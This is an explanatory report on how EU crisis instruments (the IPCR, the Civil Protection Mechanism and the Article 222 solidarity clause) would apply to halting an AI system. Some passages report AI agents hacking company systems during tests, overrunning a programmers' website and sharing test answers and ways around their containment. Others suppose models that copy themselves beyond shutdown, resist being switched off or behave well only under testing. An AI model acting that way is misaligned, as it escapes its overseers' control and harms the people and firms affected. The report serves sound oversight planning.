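# EU crisis coordination and the solidarity clause in an AI emergency

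## The three instruments and what a halt would require

The European Union has three general instruments for a sudden disaster. The Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) brings governments and EU institutions together in Brussels. The Union Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM) lets an affected country ask others for teams, equipment and expertise. Under the solidarity clause, Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the Union and its members assist a state that has suffered a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster. The EU developed these instruments in response to bombings, floods and similar events, and did not design them for an AI system that has to be stopped in several countries at once.

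Halting an AI system means stopping a training run, taking a model out of service, or cutting power or network access to the computers that run it. The hardest case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the system. The company, the computers and the users may then all be in different member states. A halt on that scale is hypothetical, but the powers officials would need for it are real, and they differ a good deal between kinds of halt.

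### What a halt consists of

Developers train a large model by running one enormous calculation for weeks or months, often in a rented data centre. To stop it from outside, an authority has to order a company to end an activity that was previously lawful. That takes regulatory power: a statute that allows such an order, a named addressee, a penalty for refusal and a court where the company can contest it. The company's own engineers carry out the order, since they know where the run is and how to end it cleanly. The order achieves little if the company is beyond the authority's reach or its engineers have lost control of the system.

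Taking a model out of service is closer to a product recall. A trained model is a very large file that an operator loads onto servers so that customers can use it. The operator may be the developer, a cloud company or any business that has obtained a copy. Withdrawing the model requires authority over a market, meaning the power to decide what firms may offer and on what terms. If only the developer hosts the model, one order may be enough. If anyone can download it, authorities may have to find hundreds of operators, and an order valid in only one member state does not stop operators in another from running it.

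Cutting power or network access is the fallback when orders fail, because it does not need the company's cooperation. A grid operator can open a breaker, a telecoms company can drop a connection, or police can enter the building with technicians. Large data centres usually have batteries and generators, so someone inside may still have to shut down equipment after power is cut at the substation. The cut may also disrupt other services, since the same building may serve a hospital or a bank. Whoever orders it needs coercive power over property, which in practice means emergency legislation or a warrant, and people on site who will carry it out.

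The police, judges and grid operators needed for a halt work under national law. Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union requires the Union to respect the essential functions of its member states, including the maintenance of law and order, and says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The police take their orders from national or regional authorities, and the Union has no force of its own to send to a data centre. Courts are independent of government, but a warrant to enter a building in Frankfurt would come from a German judge applying German procedure. Grid operators are companies, some of them private, and national authorities give them instructions in an emergency, although the Union can also legislate on energy. Article 73 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union likewise lets governments arrange cooperation between their national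 security departments among themselves, "under their responsibility".

The Union might still be able to bring about a halt through its member states. The same Article 4 contains a duty of sincere cooperation, under which member states must take "any appropriate measure" to fulfil obligations that arise from the acts of the Union's institutions. If the Union had lawfully adopted a binding order to stop a model, a national government would have to help enforce it, using its own police if necessary.

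A reluctant government would probably answer that a runaway AI system is a matter of national security and therefore its own responsibility. It is disputed how far such an argument holds. Article 72 TFEU contains a similar reservation for law and order and internal security, limited to the part of the treaty on borders, migration, justice and policing. The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, has interpreted it in a series of decisions. *Art. 72 TFEU as Seen by the Court of Justice* examines whether the provision is a mere reminder, an exception or a derogation. The answer matters for a halt because a derogation might release a government from Union obligations that a reminder would leave in place.

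### What the Union has power to do

Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the Union has only the powers that its member states have given it, and the states keep the rest. Two further limits apply to how the Union uses its powers. Under subsidiarity, it acts in areas it shares with the states only where they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Under proportionality, it may do no more than the aim requires. A halt across several countries seems to meet the subsidiarity test easily. Proportionality would be harder to show, since a company could argue that shutting down a whole data centre to stop one model went further than necessary.

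Article 2 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union defines how far the Union's powers extend in different fields. In a few fields, such as the customs union, the Union has exclusive competence and states may legislate only with its permission. In fields of shared competence, both may pass binding laws, but states may do so only to the extent that the Union has not. These fields include the internal market, energy, and the area of freedom, security and justice, which covers much of policing. In fields of supporting competence, the Union may support, coordinate or supplement what states do, but it may not take over from them or harmonise their laws.

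Civil protection, the field to which most disaster response belongs, is in the supporting group. EUR-Lex's glossary entry *Civil protection* defines it as protecting people, property and the environment from all natural and human-caused disasters, including through planning and preparation. The Union can adopt binding acts on civil protection, and the UCPM rests on one, so the European Commission's page on areas of EU action slightly overstates the limit when it describes the Union as having no power to pass laws in such fields. Article 196, the treaty's civil protection article, does not allow the Union to harmonise national laws and regulations, so the Union could not use it to give every member state the same statutory power to switch off a data centre.

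The different ways of halting a system fall on different sides of this division. An order to withdraw a model from service concerns the single market, where the Union can legislate and can give itself or national regulators the power to act. An order to stop training may have the same legal basis if the law treats training as a step towards placing a product on that market. Cutting a system's electricity is a matter of law and order, where the Union's authority is weakest. The UCPM and the solidarity clause, the two disaster instruments that supply practical help, are designed for assistance rather than for regulating companies.

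The Treaty on European Union sets separate rules for foreign policy, under which governments decide almost everything by unanimity and may not pass legislation. Those rules would apply to much of the response if the computers or the developer were outside Europe.

### The institutions an official would deal with

Ministers from the member states meet in the Council of the European Union ("the Council"), which coordinates policy and passes laws with the European Parliament. Its decisions normally need a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 per cent of the members, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. Under Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union, at least four states are needed to block a decision, so a government can be outvoted and still have to comply.

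Each member state in turn chairs the Council for six months, and the chair is called the Presidency. Ireland took over from Cyprus on 1 July 2026, as GCN reported in *Activists say "humanity must win" as Ireland assumes EU Presidency* (2026). The Presidency decides whether to activate the IPCR, so which government makes that decision depends on when the emergency occurs. In a long emergency, responsibility could pass from one Presidency to the next.

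Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the Union, ranks below the ministers and prepares the Council's decisions. The ambassadors live in Brussels, cover every policy area and can meet at short notice.

The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes laws, oversees their application and runs programmes. Its members may not take instructions from any government. Its two services that matter for an AI emergency are the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, and the Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC), which is staffed round the clock and runs the Union Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM).

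The High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy conducts the Union's foreign policy and is also a vice-president of the Commission. The European External Action Service, the diplomatic corps that supports the High Representative, has intelligence and military expertise that the Commission lacks.

The European Council is a separate body from the Council, despite the similar name. Its members are the heads of state or government, its own full-time president and the president of the Commission. It sets political direction, generally by consensus, and has no legislative role. Its president can call a special meeting when necessary, but if the leaders decided to stop an AI system, another body would still have to adopt a legal act before a company had to comply.

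### Where the instruments came from

*The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)*, a guide from the Council of the European Union, traces the IPCR arrangements to four events: the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Madrid bombings and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, and the London bombings of 2005. European governments had to respond to all four, although two took place outside Europe. In 2006 the Council adopted the emergency and crisis coordination arrangements, a platform for member states to exchange information and coordinate action in a major crisis.

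The IPCR replaced that platform on 25 June 2013, because the Council wanted something more flexible that drew on existing staff and structures. The Presidency leads it through informal roundtables with the affected states, the Commission and relevant experts, in a lighter or fuller mode as the situation requires. Luxembourg, which then held the Presidency, first activated it in October 2015 over the arrival of refugees and migrants. The IPCR had no proper legal text until the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* (2018). The decision defines a crisis as any situation, whatever its cause, whose impact or political significance is wide enough to require a timely response at the Union's political level. A failing AI system could qualify, as could an epidemic. The decision also leaves member states' responsibilities unchanged, and the IPCR may not replace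 or duplicate other Union mechanisms.

The UCPM is older, with a predecessor that the Council set up in 2001 and recast in 2007. The current law is *Decision No 1313/2013/EU* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2013), which covers natural and man-made disasters and expressly names technological ones. An affected country requests help, the ERCC forwards the request, and other countries offer what they can spare. Each state keeps primary responsibility for protecting people on its own territory. A 2019 amendment added a reserve of capacities called rescEU (EUR-Lex, *Strengthening EU disaster prevention, preparedness and response*). A successor regulation may soon replace the whole decision. Governments were still negotiating it in February 2026, judging by the Council of the European Union's *Second partial Presidency Compromise on Cluster 2 of UCPM-HER* (2026).

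The solidarity clause also has its roots in the Madrid bombings of March 2004, after which governments anticipated it, according to EUR-Lex's *Solidarity clause*. It became part of treaty law through the Lisbon Treaty, a revision of the Union's founding treaties that governments signed in 2007 and that took effect in December 2009. The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French research centre on European affairs, points out that Lisbon gave the Union no new exclusive powers, and it lists civil protection among the fields where the Union only supports the states. Article 222, which contains the solidarity clause, likewise creates no new instrument. It commits the Union to mobilise "all the instruments at its disposal", including military resources that member states make available.

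The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2014/415/EU* (2014) sets out the practical rules for the clause. Only the affected state can invoke it, and only once a crisis clearly overwhelms what that state can do with existing means. The clause uses much of the same machinery as the other two instruments. When a state invokes it, the Presidency must activate the IPCR if it has not already done so, the ERCC becomes the contact point for national authorities, and the UCPM is among the first tools the Commission would use.

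### Convening, coordinating and binding

Emergency instruments can look more powerful than they are, because news reports describe both a meeting of ministers and an order to a company as "Europe acts". It helps to ask whether each instrument can convene governments, coordinate what they do, or bind anyone.

Convening means bringing governments together, as EU leaders did for AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on Friday 13 November 2026. *Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) previewed the meeting as likely to shape Europe's approach to the technology. The leaders heard from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research contributed to modern AI, and Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI company Mistral. It was their first in-depth discussion of the subject, and *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*,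 in The Brussels Times, reported that they agreed to return to it on 5 February 2027. The talk soon moved on to Ukraine, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of *Politico*'s reporting. A meeting like this can change minds and may be the precondition for everything else, but it gave no government or company a new legal duty to stop anything.

Coordination means aligning what governments do so that their separate actions support each other. A country without enough aircraft to fight its forest fires can ask for help through the UCPM. Other countries offer planes, and the ERCC works out who sends what, so that the country does not receive six planes and no ground crews. The teams stay under the command of the states that sent them, and a government that fears fires at home can keep its planes. For an AI halt, the equivalent would be several governments agreeing to cut off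 the same model at the same hour. That could work well among willing governments, but a single government that refused could undo the halt if the model kept running on its territory.

To bind a state or a company is to place it under a legal obligation. EU law binds mobile phone operators, for example, which generally may not add a roaming surcharge for ordinary use in another member state, even if they or their home governments object to the rule. Whether a binding rule could produce a halt depends on whom it binds and what it requires them to do. Article 222 TFEU binds governments, since the other member states "shall assist" a stricken state that asks for help. But a declaration attached to the treaties, which the Council of the European Union cites at the start of its 2014 decision, lets each of them choose the most appropriate means of doing so. A government could plausibly claim to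 have met its obligation by sending ten engineers, even if it left its own data centres running.

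## Recognising an AI emergency and raising the alarm

Each of the three instruments depends on someone noticing that an AI system has gone wrong, judging how serious the failure is, and telling the officials who can activate the IPCR or ask for help through the UCPM. After an earthquake, this takes minutes because the damage is visible. An AI failure may cause no visible damage, and the first people to notice it will probably be engineers at the company that built the system, quite possibly outside Europe.

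Separate EU laws place reporting duties on AI developers, on operators of essential services such as power grids and hospitals, and on national governments. The reports go to separate offices. Governments have mapped the whole route from the first report to the Council for cyber incidents, but not for AI incidents.

### Reports from AI companies

The AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, whose failures could do damage across the Union. Article 55 requires their providers to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the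 EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal. The note also suggests that the template should show clearly whether a report is the first, an update or the last, which would help a duty officer handling several reports at once.

Article 55 requires companies to report without "undue delay" but doesn't set a deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 does, but only for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. The middle column below gives the deadlines for a first report from the Code's safety and security chapter, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The right-hand column gives the deadlines in Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps to run critical infrastructure. Reports on those systems go to a national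 market surveillance authority, which must notify the Commission immediately.

| Kind of harm | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
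| Infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be well after the harm. If attackers break into a bank on a Monday and the company traces the attack to its model on Thursday, it has five days from Thursday to report. The company cannot wait for proof, because it must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the breach.

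The company's first report sets out when the incident began, who suffered harm, the chain of events, which model was involved and what evidence exists. It also describes the company's response so far and any action it recommends to the authorities. That recommendation could matter a great deal in a halt, since a developer that had lost control of its model might need governments to act against copies it could not reach. The analysis of root causes can follow. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Four weeks is a long time in an emergency, so the AI Office would have to get most of its news by telephone.

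This channel had its first real use in the summer of 2026, after several incidents. On 31 July, Commission officials said that the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about hacking incidents before the public heard (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. One official said the companies would send more information and the Commission would consider whether to follow up more formally.

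In September the Commission confirmed it had received an incident report about another case, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Thousands of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step human guidance, had taken over a German website for programmers. They left about 18,000 messages, exchanging answers to test questions and ways around the barriers meant to contain them. A Commission spokesman said there had been "many losses of control recently" and that officials were in close contact with OpenAI.

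Companies talked to Brussels, at least about incidents that became public anyway. These conversations between developer and regulator would have worked less well if the developer had been slow to understand what its system was doing or had preferred to keep quiet.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act has a second channel that does not depend on the provider. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, and under Article 90 it can issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The panel must give its reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact point at the provider. After informing the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative, the Commission can then use its powers to demand information and evaluate the model.

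The panel does not have to show that anyone has suffered harm, so its alert suits a developing danger better than an incident report does. But Article 90 sets no deadline for the panel or for the Commission's response, and both may decide not to act. The experts also work outside the companies, so they depend largely on published research, what the AI Office shares with them and what insiders are willing to say.

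The Code of Practice may help a little with that last source. Signatories must make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents, either to the company or directly to the AI Office. The Code also lists not retaliating against staff who take safety concerns to the authorities, but only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

### The cybersecurity route to the Council

Cybersecurity law has shorter deadlines and covers far more organisations. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 applies to 18 sectors, including energy, transport, banking, health and digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists them all. Under Article 23, an organisation that suffers a significant incident has 24 hours to send an early warning to its national cyber response team or authority, saying whether it suspects a malicious act and whether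 the effects could cross a border. Within 72 hours it must send a first assessment of severity and impact, and a final report normally follows within a month of that assessment.

An incident is significant if it has caused or is capable of causing severe disruption. A grid operator that finds an intruder in its control system therefore has to give warning even if the power supply has not been disrupted.

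AI development is not one of the 18 sectors NIS2 covers, but a developer that runs its own data centres or sells cloud services may fall under digital infrastructure. The directive also relies on each member state to write its rules into national law. Governments had until October 2024 to do so, and in July 2026 the Commission was still calling for transposition "as a matter of urgency".

The Cyber Resilience Act has imposed a similar duty on manufacturers of digital products since 11 September 2026. They must warn of a flaw that attackers are exploiting, or of a severe incident affecting a product's security, within 24 hours and send fuller details within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). An AI tool sold as software could fall under the Act, so the tool's manufacturer, the victim and the company that trained the underlying model might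 all report the same attack.

A Council recommendation of June 2025, usually called the cyber blueprint, describes how to escalate a serious cyber incident. Suppose an attack disrupts electricity companies in two neighbouring countries. Each company alerts its national response team, which informs the other affected state and ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency. The response teams compare technical evidence through their own network. Under NIS2, an incident is large-scale if the disruption exceeds one state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two states. EU-CyCLONe, the network of national cyber crisis authorities, deals with such incidents. Its members assess how the attack affects each country, propose ways to limit the damage, and brief political leaders. The Presidency can activate the IPCR.

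EU-CyCLONe coordinates but cannot give orders to companies or governments, and the blueprint is a non-binding recommendation. NIS2 sets no deadline in hours for passing an incident from the response teams to EU-CyCLONe, or from there to ministers. Still, the people at each stage know whom to alert next and can practise together.

They could use the same route for an AI emergency that was also a cyber incident. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data, or services that depend on computer networks. That definition covers a model that breaks into other people's servers, but not one that helps someone make a dangerous biological virus, or one whose developer has discovered that it behaves well only during tests.

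Governments have a more general duty under the UCPM. Article 14 of the 2013 decision requires a member state where a disaster has occurred or is imminent to notify, without delay, any other member states it could affect. The state must also notify the Commission if the effects could be significant. The article does not restrict the cause of the disaster, so a government could send such a notice about an AI system, but only after concluding that it was facing a disaster.

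### When an AI failure counts as a disaster

The UCPM decision and the 2014 decision on the solidarity clause both count "any situation" as a disaster if its impact on people, property or the environment is severe, or if it "may have" such an impact. "Any situation" is broad enough to include a software failure, and "may have" covers harm that has not happened yet. Neither decision specifies how likely the harm has to be, or how bad it has to be to count as severe. The definition is also limited to three kinds of impact, so an AI system that manipulated an election might do grave damage to a country without clearly harming people, the environment or property in the sense the drafters had in mind.

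Under the IPCR, the Council can treat a situation as a crisis because of its political significance, so ministers could meet about an AI system even if lawyers were still arguing over whether the situation met this definition of a disaster. The definition does matter for practical help through the UCPM and for the solidarity clause, which also requires that the crisis overwhelm the affected state.

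An AI-driven attack on a power grid that cut electricity to several regions in January would clearly have a severe impact on people. Hospitals would switch to generators, heating would stop and people might die. The impact would be severe whatever the cause, so a government can ask for generators without first proving that an AI system was responsible.

The reporting duties fit this case less well than the definition does. The grid operator has to send its early warning within 24 hours, but it may not know that the attackers used AI. The developer's two-day deadline applies to "serious and irreversible" disruption, and the developer could argue that a blackout which engineers repaired overnight was reversible. The five-day deadline for cyberattacks would probably apply instead. If the attackers had downloaded a freely available model and run it on their own machines, its developer might never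 learn of the attack. Authorities would then receive a report of an ordinary cyber incident, and someone would still have to work out that several governments needed to stop the same model.

It is debatable whether a model that has escaped its developer's control counts as a disaster if it has caused no visible damage. Suppose a model has copied itself to rented servers in three countries and its developer can no longer shut it down, but nobody has been harmed so far. A government that wanted help would rely on the words "may have" in the definition of a disaster, and it could point out that civil protection authorities act before a cracked dam bursts. The UCPM also allows a state to request assistance when a disaster is imminent. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, has said that the EU considers loss of control one of the most serious security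 risks, as reported in Anews' *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026).

A sceptical government would reply that almost anything "may" have a severe impact, and that a chemical plant is not a disaster merely because it could explode. Engineers can estimate how much water a failed dam would send to each village, but nobody has a comparable method for an escaped model. The case would therefore depend on evidence of what the model could do and how hard it would be to contain. The agents on the German programmers' website show why that evidence matters. The Commission's spokesman spoke of losses of control, but a flood of messages on a website that anyone can edit falls far short of a severe impact on people or property.

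The developer might also dispute its duty to report such an escape. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which include a model transferring its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage. But the Code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident by its harm: death or serious injury to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. A company could therefore argue that an escape that had not yet caused such harm was not a serious incident. The argument looks weak for a signatory, since it would leave much of the five-day rule without effect, but lawyers could still spend several of the five days debating it.

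It might also be unclear which government should raise the alarm. Article 14 gives that job to the state where the disaster occurs or is likely to occur. If a model has copies in three countries and a developer in a fourth, each government could plausibly wait for another to go first.

A dangerous training run that has harmed no one fits the definition of a disaster worst. Suppose a company is training a model in a European data centre, and early tests suggest the finished system could design biological weapons or resist attempts to shut it down. A disaster would follow only if the company continued, the model turned out as the tests suggest, and someone misused it or failed to contain it. The words "may have" could perhaps cover this, but a government would be asking others to treat a forecast as a disaster while the company was acting lawfully and might be bringing investment to the country.

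Article 222 lets the Union use its instruments to prevent a terrorist threat, but for natural and man-made disasters it provides only for assisting a member state that is the "victim" of one. The 2014 Council decision implements the treaty and cannot widen it, so the phrase "may have" in the decision probably cannot turn the solidarity clause into a general power of prevention. The UCPM does cover prevention, but mostly through work such as risk assessments and planning. Teams and equipment are of little use against a training run if the company can stop it but is unwilling to.

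Most of the reporting channels would also give no warning. A training run that has harmed no one is not a serious incident, so no reporting deadline applies. The Code recognises near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. However, companies only have to report data on near misses that appear to be connected to an actual serious incident, and even then the data can wait until after the first report. Article 52 of the AI Act does require a company to notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model will meet the conditions for systemic risk, usually because of the amount of computing used to train it. That could alert the AI Office to a very large run before it finished, although size is only a rough guide to danger. The scientific panel could issue an alert about such a run if somebody told its members about the test results.

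### The missing route for AI incidents

The AI Act sets out no procedure for the AI Office to alert the Presidency to an alarming report. It contains no duty to pass a serious-incident report to the ERCC or the Council, and it creates no crisis network comparable to EU-CyCLONe. An alarm would probably still get through, because Commission departments share information in a crisis through an internal alert system, ARGUS, and officials in Brussels can phone each other. How quickly it got through would depend on whether the person on duty recognised what the report meant.

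The Commission's July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI could have settled this, but none of its nine key actions is a crisis procedure. The plan proposes a European capacity for evaluating AI models, rules for access to models with advanced cyber skills, and a secure platform for testing them. It also includes guidance on AI-powered threats, better handling of software flaws, a campaign to repair open-source software, a competition for AI tools that fix vulnerabilities, computing time and training courses. The evaluation capacity could give early warning of dangerous models, but the Commission does not expect to set it up until 2027.

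The nearest thing to an emergency plan is a set of contingency measures in the proposed access rules. The Commission calls these rules a European Blueprint for structured access, and they are separate from the Council's cyber blueprint. The measures would set out what the EU does if a company or a foreign government withdraws access to an AI model that European defenders rely on. Losing access is a reasonable worry, since most leading models come from outside Europe, but it is a different problem from halting a model that Europeans need to stop.

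Member states received an official account of that summer's incidents at the AI Board's meeting on 17 September, where the agenda included a technical presentation by Commission officials, according to Ekonomist's *AB ülkeleri yapay zeka kurallarını görüşecek*, which cited Politico. The meeting came almost seven weeks after the Commission had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were briefing it. Governments may well have heard more through other contacts in the meantime, and a regular meeting of regulators was a sensible place to discuss past incidents. But if a model were still spreading, member states would need a briefing the same day.

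Some governments have not decided which national authority would receive an AI report. Member states had until August 2025 to designate the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and 16 of the 27 missed the deadline, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek account of another Politico report. In November 2026 Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Slovakia and Hungary had still not chosen an authority, and ten others had made only provisional decisions that needed formal approval. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the late states.

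The delay matters less for reports about the most capable models, which go directly to the AI Office, than for reports about high-risk systems, which Article 73 sends to national authorities first. A company whose grid-control software failed in one of the six countries would have two days to report the failure but no designated AI authority to report it to. In a halt, the AI Office would also have no obvious counterpart in that country to explain which data centres were involved and who could enter them.

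Just before EU leaders met in Dublin, Finland and Estonia called for EU-level arrangements to respond to serious AI incidents. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reported the request, which they made in a letter obtained by Politico. They also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently, and presented both measures, along with investment in European AI, as part of managing the technology responsibly. In October, Hungary had suggested a network of national contact points for losses of control. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026), an AFP report from Dublin, confirmed the Finnish and Estonian request and noted that nobody had expected major decisions at the meeting.

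The Commission has criticised Estonia for delays in setting up national supervision under the AI Act, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. Liisa Pakosta, the minister responsible, said that the necessary decisions could come at the start of the next parliament's term and that she would prefer a central EU authority to oversee AI. A central authority would give companies one place to send their reports, but it would still need an agreed way to bring in the Presidency, the ERCC and the national governments whose police and grid operators would carry out a halt.

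Besides incidents, the leaders in Dublin discussed children's rights, elections, market power, cybersecurity, international safeguards for advanced systems and investment, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reported that ministers meeting in Brussels on 1 December called for a global agreement on AI safety. When the leaders return to AI in February, Finland and Estonia will have another chance to press for an incident plan.

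## Activating the Integrated Political Crisis Response

Suppose a developer has warned the AI Office that its model is running out of control on rented servers in several member states, and an official there has decided to call the Presidency. Governments would then need to compare what they know and find out what their neighbours are about to do, which is the purpose of the IPCR. The Council of the European Union's 2018 decision sets out the IPCR's rules in sixteen articles, most of them about meetings, reports and who has to inform whom.

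### Who can start it

Under Article 4 of the decision, any member state may invite the Presidency to activate the IPCR, but the Presidency can decline. Before deciding, it must consult the Commission, the High Representative and, "as appropriate", the affected states. It may also seek advice from EU agencies, other governments and outside organisations. In an AI emergency, it would probably start with the AI Office, which would have the developer's report.

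Activation requires no vote, minimum number of affected states or waiting period, so the Presidency could act after a few telephone calls. It must then notify the Council's Secretary-General, brief Coreper on the crisis and how it plans to proceed, and inform the European Parliament "without delay". Because the Parliament has 720 members, the Presidency should assume that the news will be public within hours.

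Officials can also activate the IPCR themselves, though only in its lighter, information-sharing mode. The Council's secretariat, the Commission's services and the European External Action Service (EEAS) must agree among themselves and consult the Presidency, but on a plain reading they do not need its consent. That could matter if the Presidency had reasons to hesitate. Ireland holds it until the end of 2026, and several large American technology companies have their European headquarters there. An Irish minister who wanted to wait for better evidence might be right, but other governments would wonder whether the companies had influenced the decision.

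Officials would be reluctant to override a Presidency, because they would soon need it to move the IPCR to full mode, which only the Presidency can do. It must do so at once if a member state invokes the solidarity clause.

In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, proposed an Emergency Security Protocol. It would let a single member state convene all 27 governments in response to threats such as sabotage, cyberattacks and drone incursions, as Martin (2026) reported in *EU chief wants joint response to cyberattacks, sabotage*. She modelled it on Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which lets a NATO member call for consultations when it feels threatened. The protocol would help a state in crisis if the Presidency did not answer its request for a meeting. However, it would only convene governments, and it is unclear whether it would cover an AI model that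 escaped by accident rather than through an attack.

Lithuania takes over the Presidency on 1 January 2027, so it would become responsible for coordinating the response to a crisis that began just before Christmas in the crisis's second week. The new Presidency could raise, lower or end the activation on its own judgement.

### From monitoring to full activation

The 2018 decision has two modes of activation, information-sharing and full. The Council of the EU's *How the IPCR crisis response mechanism works* adds a third mode, monitoring, which legally falls short of activation. In monitoring mode, the Council's secretariat, in agreement with the Presidency, opens a page on the IPCR's protected web platform, possibly at the request of a member state or the Commission. Officials post the reports they already have and don't have to write new ones.

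For an escaped model, the page might contain the developer's incident report, a warning from a national cyber agency and a data-centre operator's note about unusual traffic. These would be useful, but each reader would have to work out alone whether the Spanish and German documents concerned the same model.

In information-sharing mode, the Commission's services and the EEAS produce Integrated Situational Awareness and Analysis (ISAA) reports. They gather the facts, existing analyses by governments and agencies, and the measures each government has taken or plans to take, then combine this material into a single overview and assess how the crisis might develop. The Presidency guides them on what ministers need to know and can ask for more or fewer reports as events change.

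The web platform can collect material for these reports through questionnaires, according to a booklet by the Council of the EU. In a halt, the questionnaires may be the most valuable thing the IPCR offers, because no single government could gather the answers by itself over a weekend. Every government could report which data centres on its territory are running the model, who has legal authority to enter them, how long a warrant would take, and whether a hospital or a bank depends on the same building.

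The quality of the ISAA reports would depend on what governments and companies were willing to share. The Commission and the EEAS have to write them with their existing staff and resources, and the Commission's planned capacity for evaluating AI models will not exist before 2027. An early report on an escaped model would therefore repeat much of what the developer had told the AI Office. Information classified above "restricted", the EU's lowest level, also has to be sent through other approved channels, so a detailed description of how the model breaks into servers might never appear on the platform.

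Activation also adds a 24-hour contact point at the ERCC, which keeps participants in touch, monitors developments and helps circulate the reports. Duty officers staff the ERCC even without activation, and the Council's public guide lists the contact point under all three modes.

Under full activation, the participants also prepare a response. They draft proposals for joint action and revise them as the situation changes, and ambassadors or ministers meet to discuss them. The response is also supposed to include common messages to the public, with help from an informal network of government communications staff. Common messages could be very useful in a halt. If one government told businesses to disconnect an AI service immediately and its neighbour told them to carry on as normal, a company with offices in both countries would not know what to do.

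The modes escalate, but a Presidency can start with any of them. It can go straight to full mode, as France did over Ukraine in 2022, or return from full mode to information-sharing once the crisis eases. Before ending an activation, it consults the Commission, the High Representative and, where appropriate, the affected states. It can leave a monitoring page open afterwards, and the Council must review the arrangements within twelve months of the end. Ending the IPCR does not lift any national order against a model or, by itself, allow a company to restart its servers.

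### Who sits at the roundtable

The Presidency can hold a roundtable in information-sharing mode, mostly to monitor events and judge whether full activation is necessary. It chooses the participants but must invite the Commission's services, the EEAS and the office of the president of the European Council. It invites the affected states and others as the crisis requires.

Recent meetings on the Middle East show how a roundtable can work. Cyprus News Agency reported that after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Cyprus, which then held the Presidency, called an emergency meeting to assess the consequences for Europe's security, energy, transport and economy. The roundtable met on 3 March and again a week later. The Bulgarian outlet Darik News described the second meeting in *Кипърското председателство свика среща относно кризата в Близкия изток* (2026). Officials from the EEAS and the Commission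 first briefed governments on the region. The participants then discussed energy supplies and prices, migration, transport, foreign information manipulation and security. Europol, the EU's police agency, contributed to the discussion of security. Governments asked questions and exchanged information, and Cyprus offered to call further meetings if necessary.

In an AI emergency, the AI Office would presumably give the opening briefing. ENISA could describe the cyber break-ins, and energy officials could explain what else would lose power if someone cut the electricity to a particular data centre.

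Article 7 of the decision also lets the Presidency invite "other relevant stakeholders and experts on certain matters". The phrase doesn't mention companies, but it easily covers a developer or a cloud provider. The company could refuse, since an invitation to a roundtable is not binding. Its presence would be awkward because its engineers would know more about the model than anyone else in the room, while the company might be about to receive the order under discussion. A sensible chair would probably hear from the engineers first and ask them to leave before governments discussed what to do.

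Contributing would not automatically entitle the engineers to read the ISAA report that followed. Only people designated by EU institutions, EU agencies and member states have access to the platform, and Coreper must authorise any disclosure to others. The Presidency may also invite representatives of foreign governments to a roundtable, and Coreper may let them see the reports on a specific crisis. Because most leading developers are American, US officials might be the only people outside the company with the authority to make it act.

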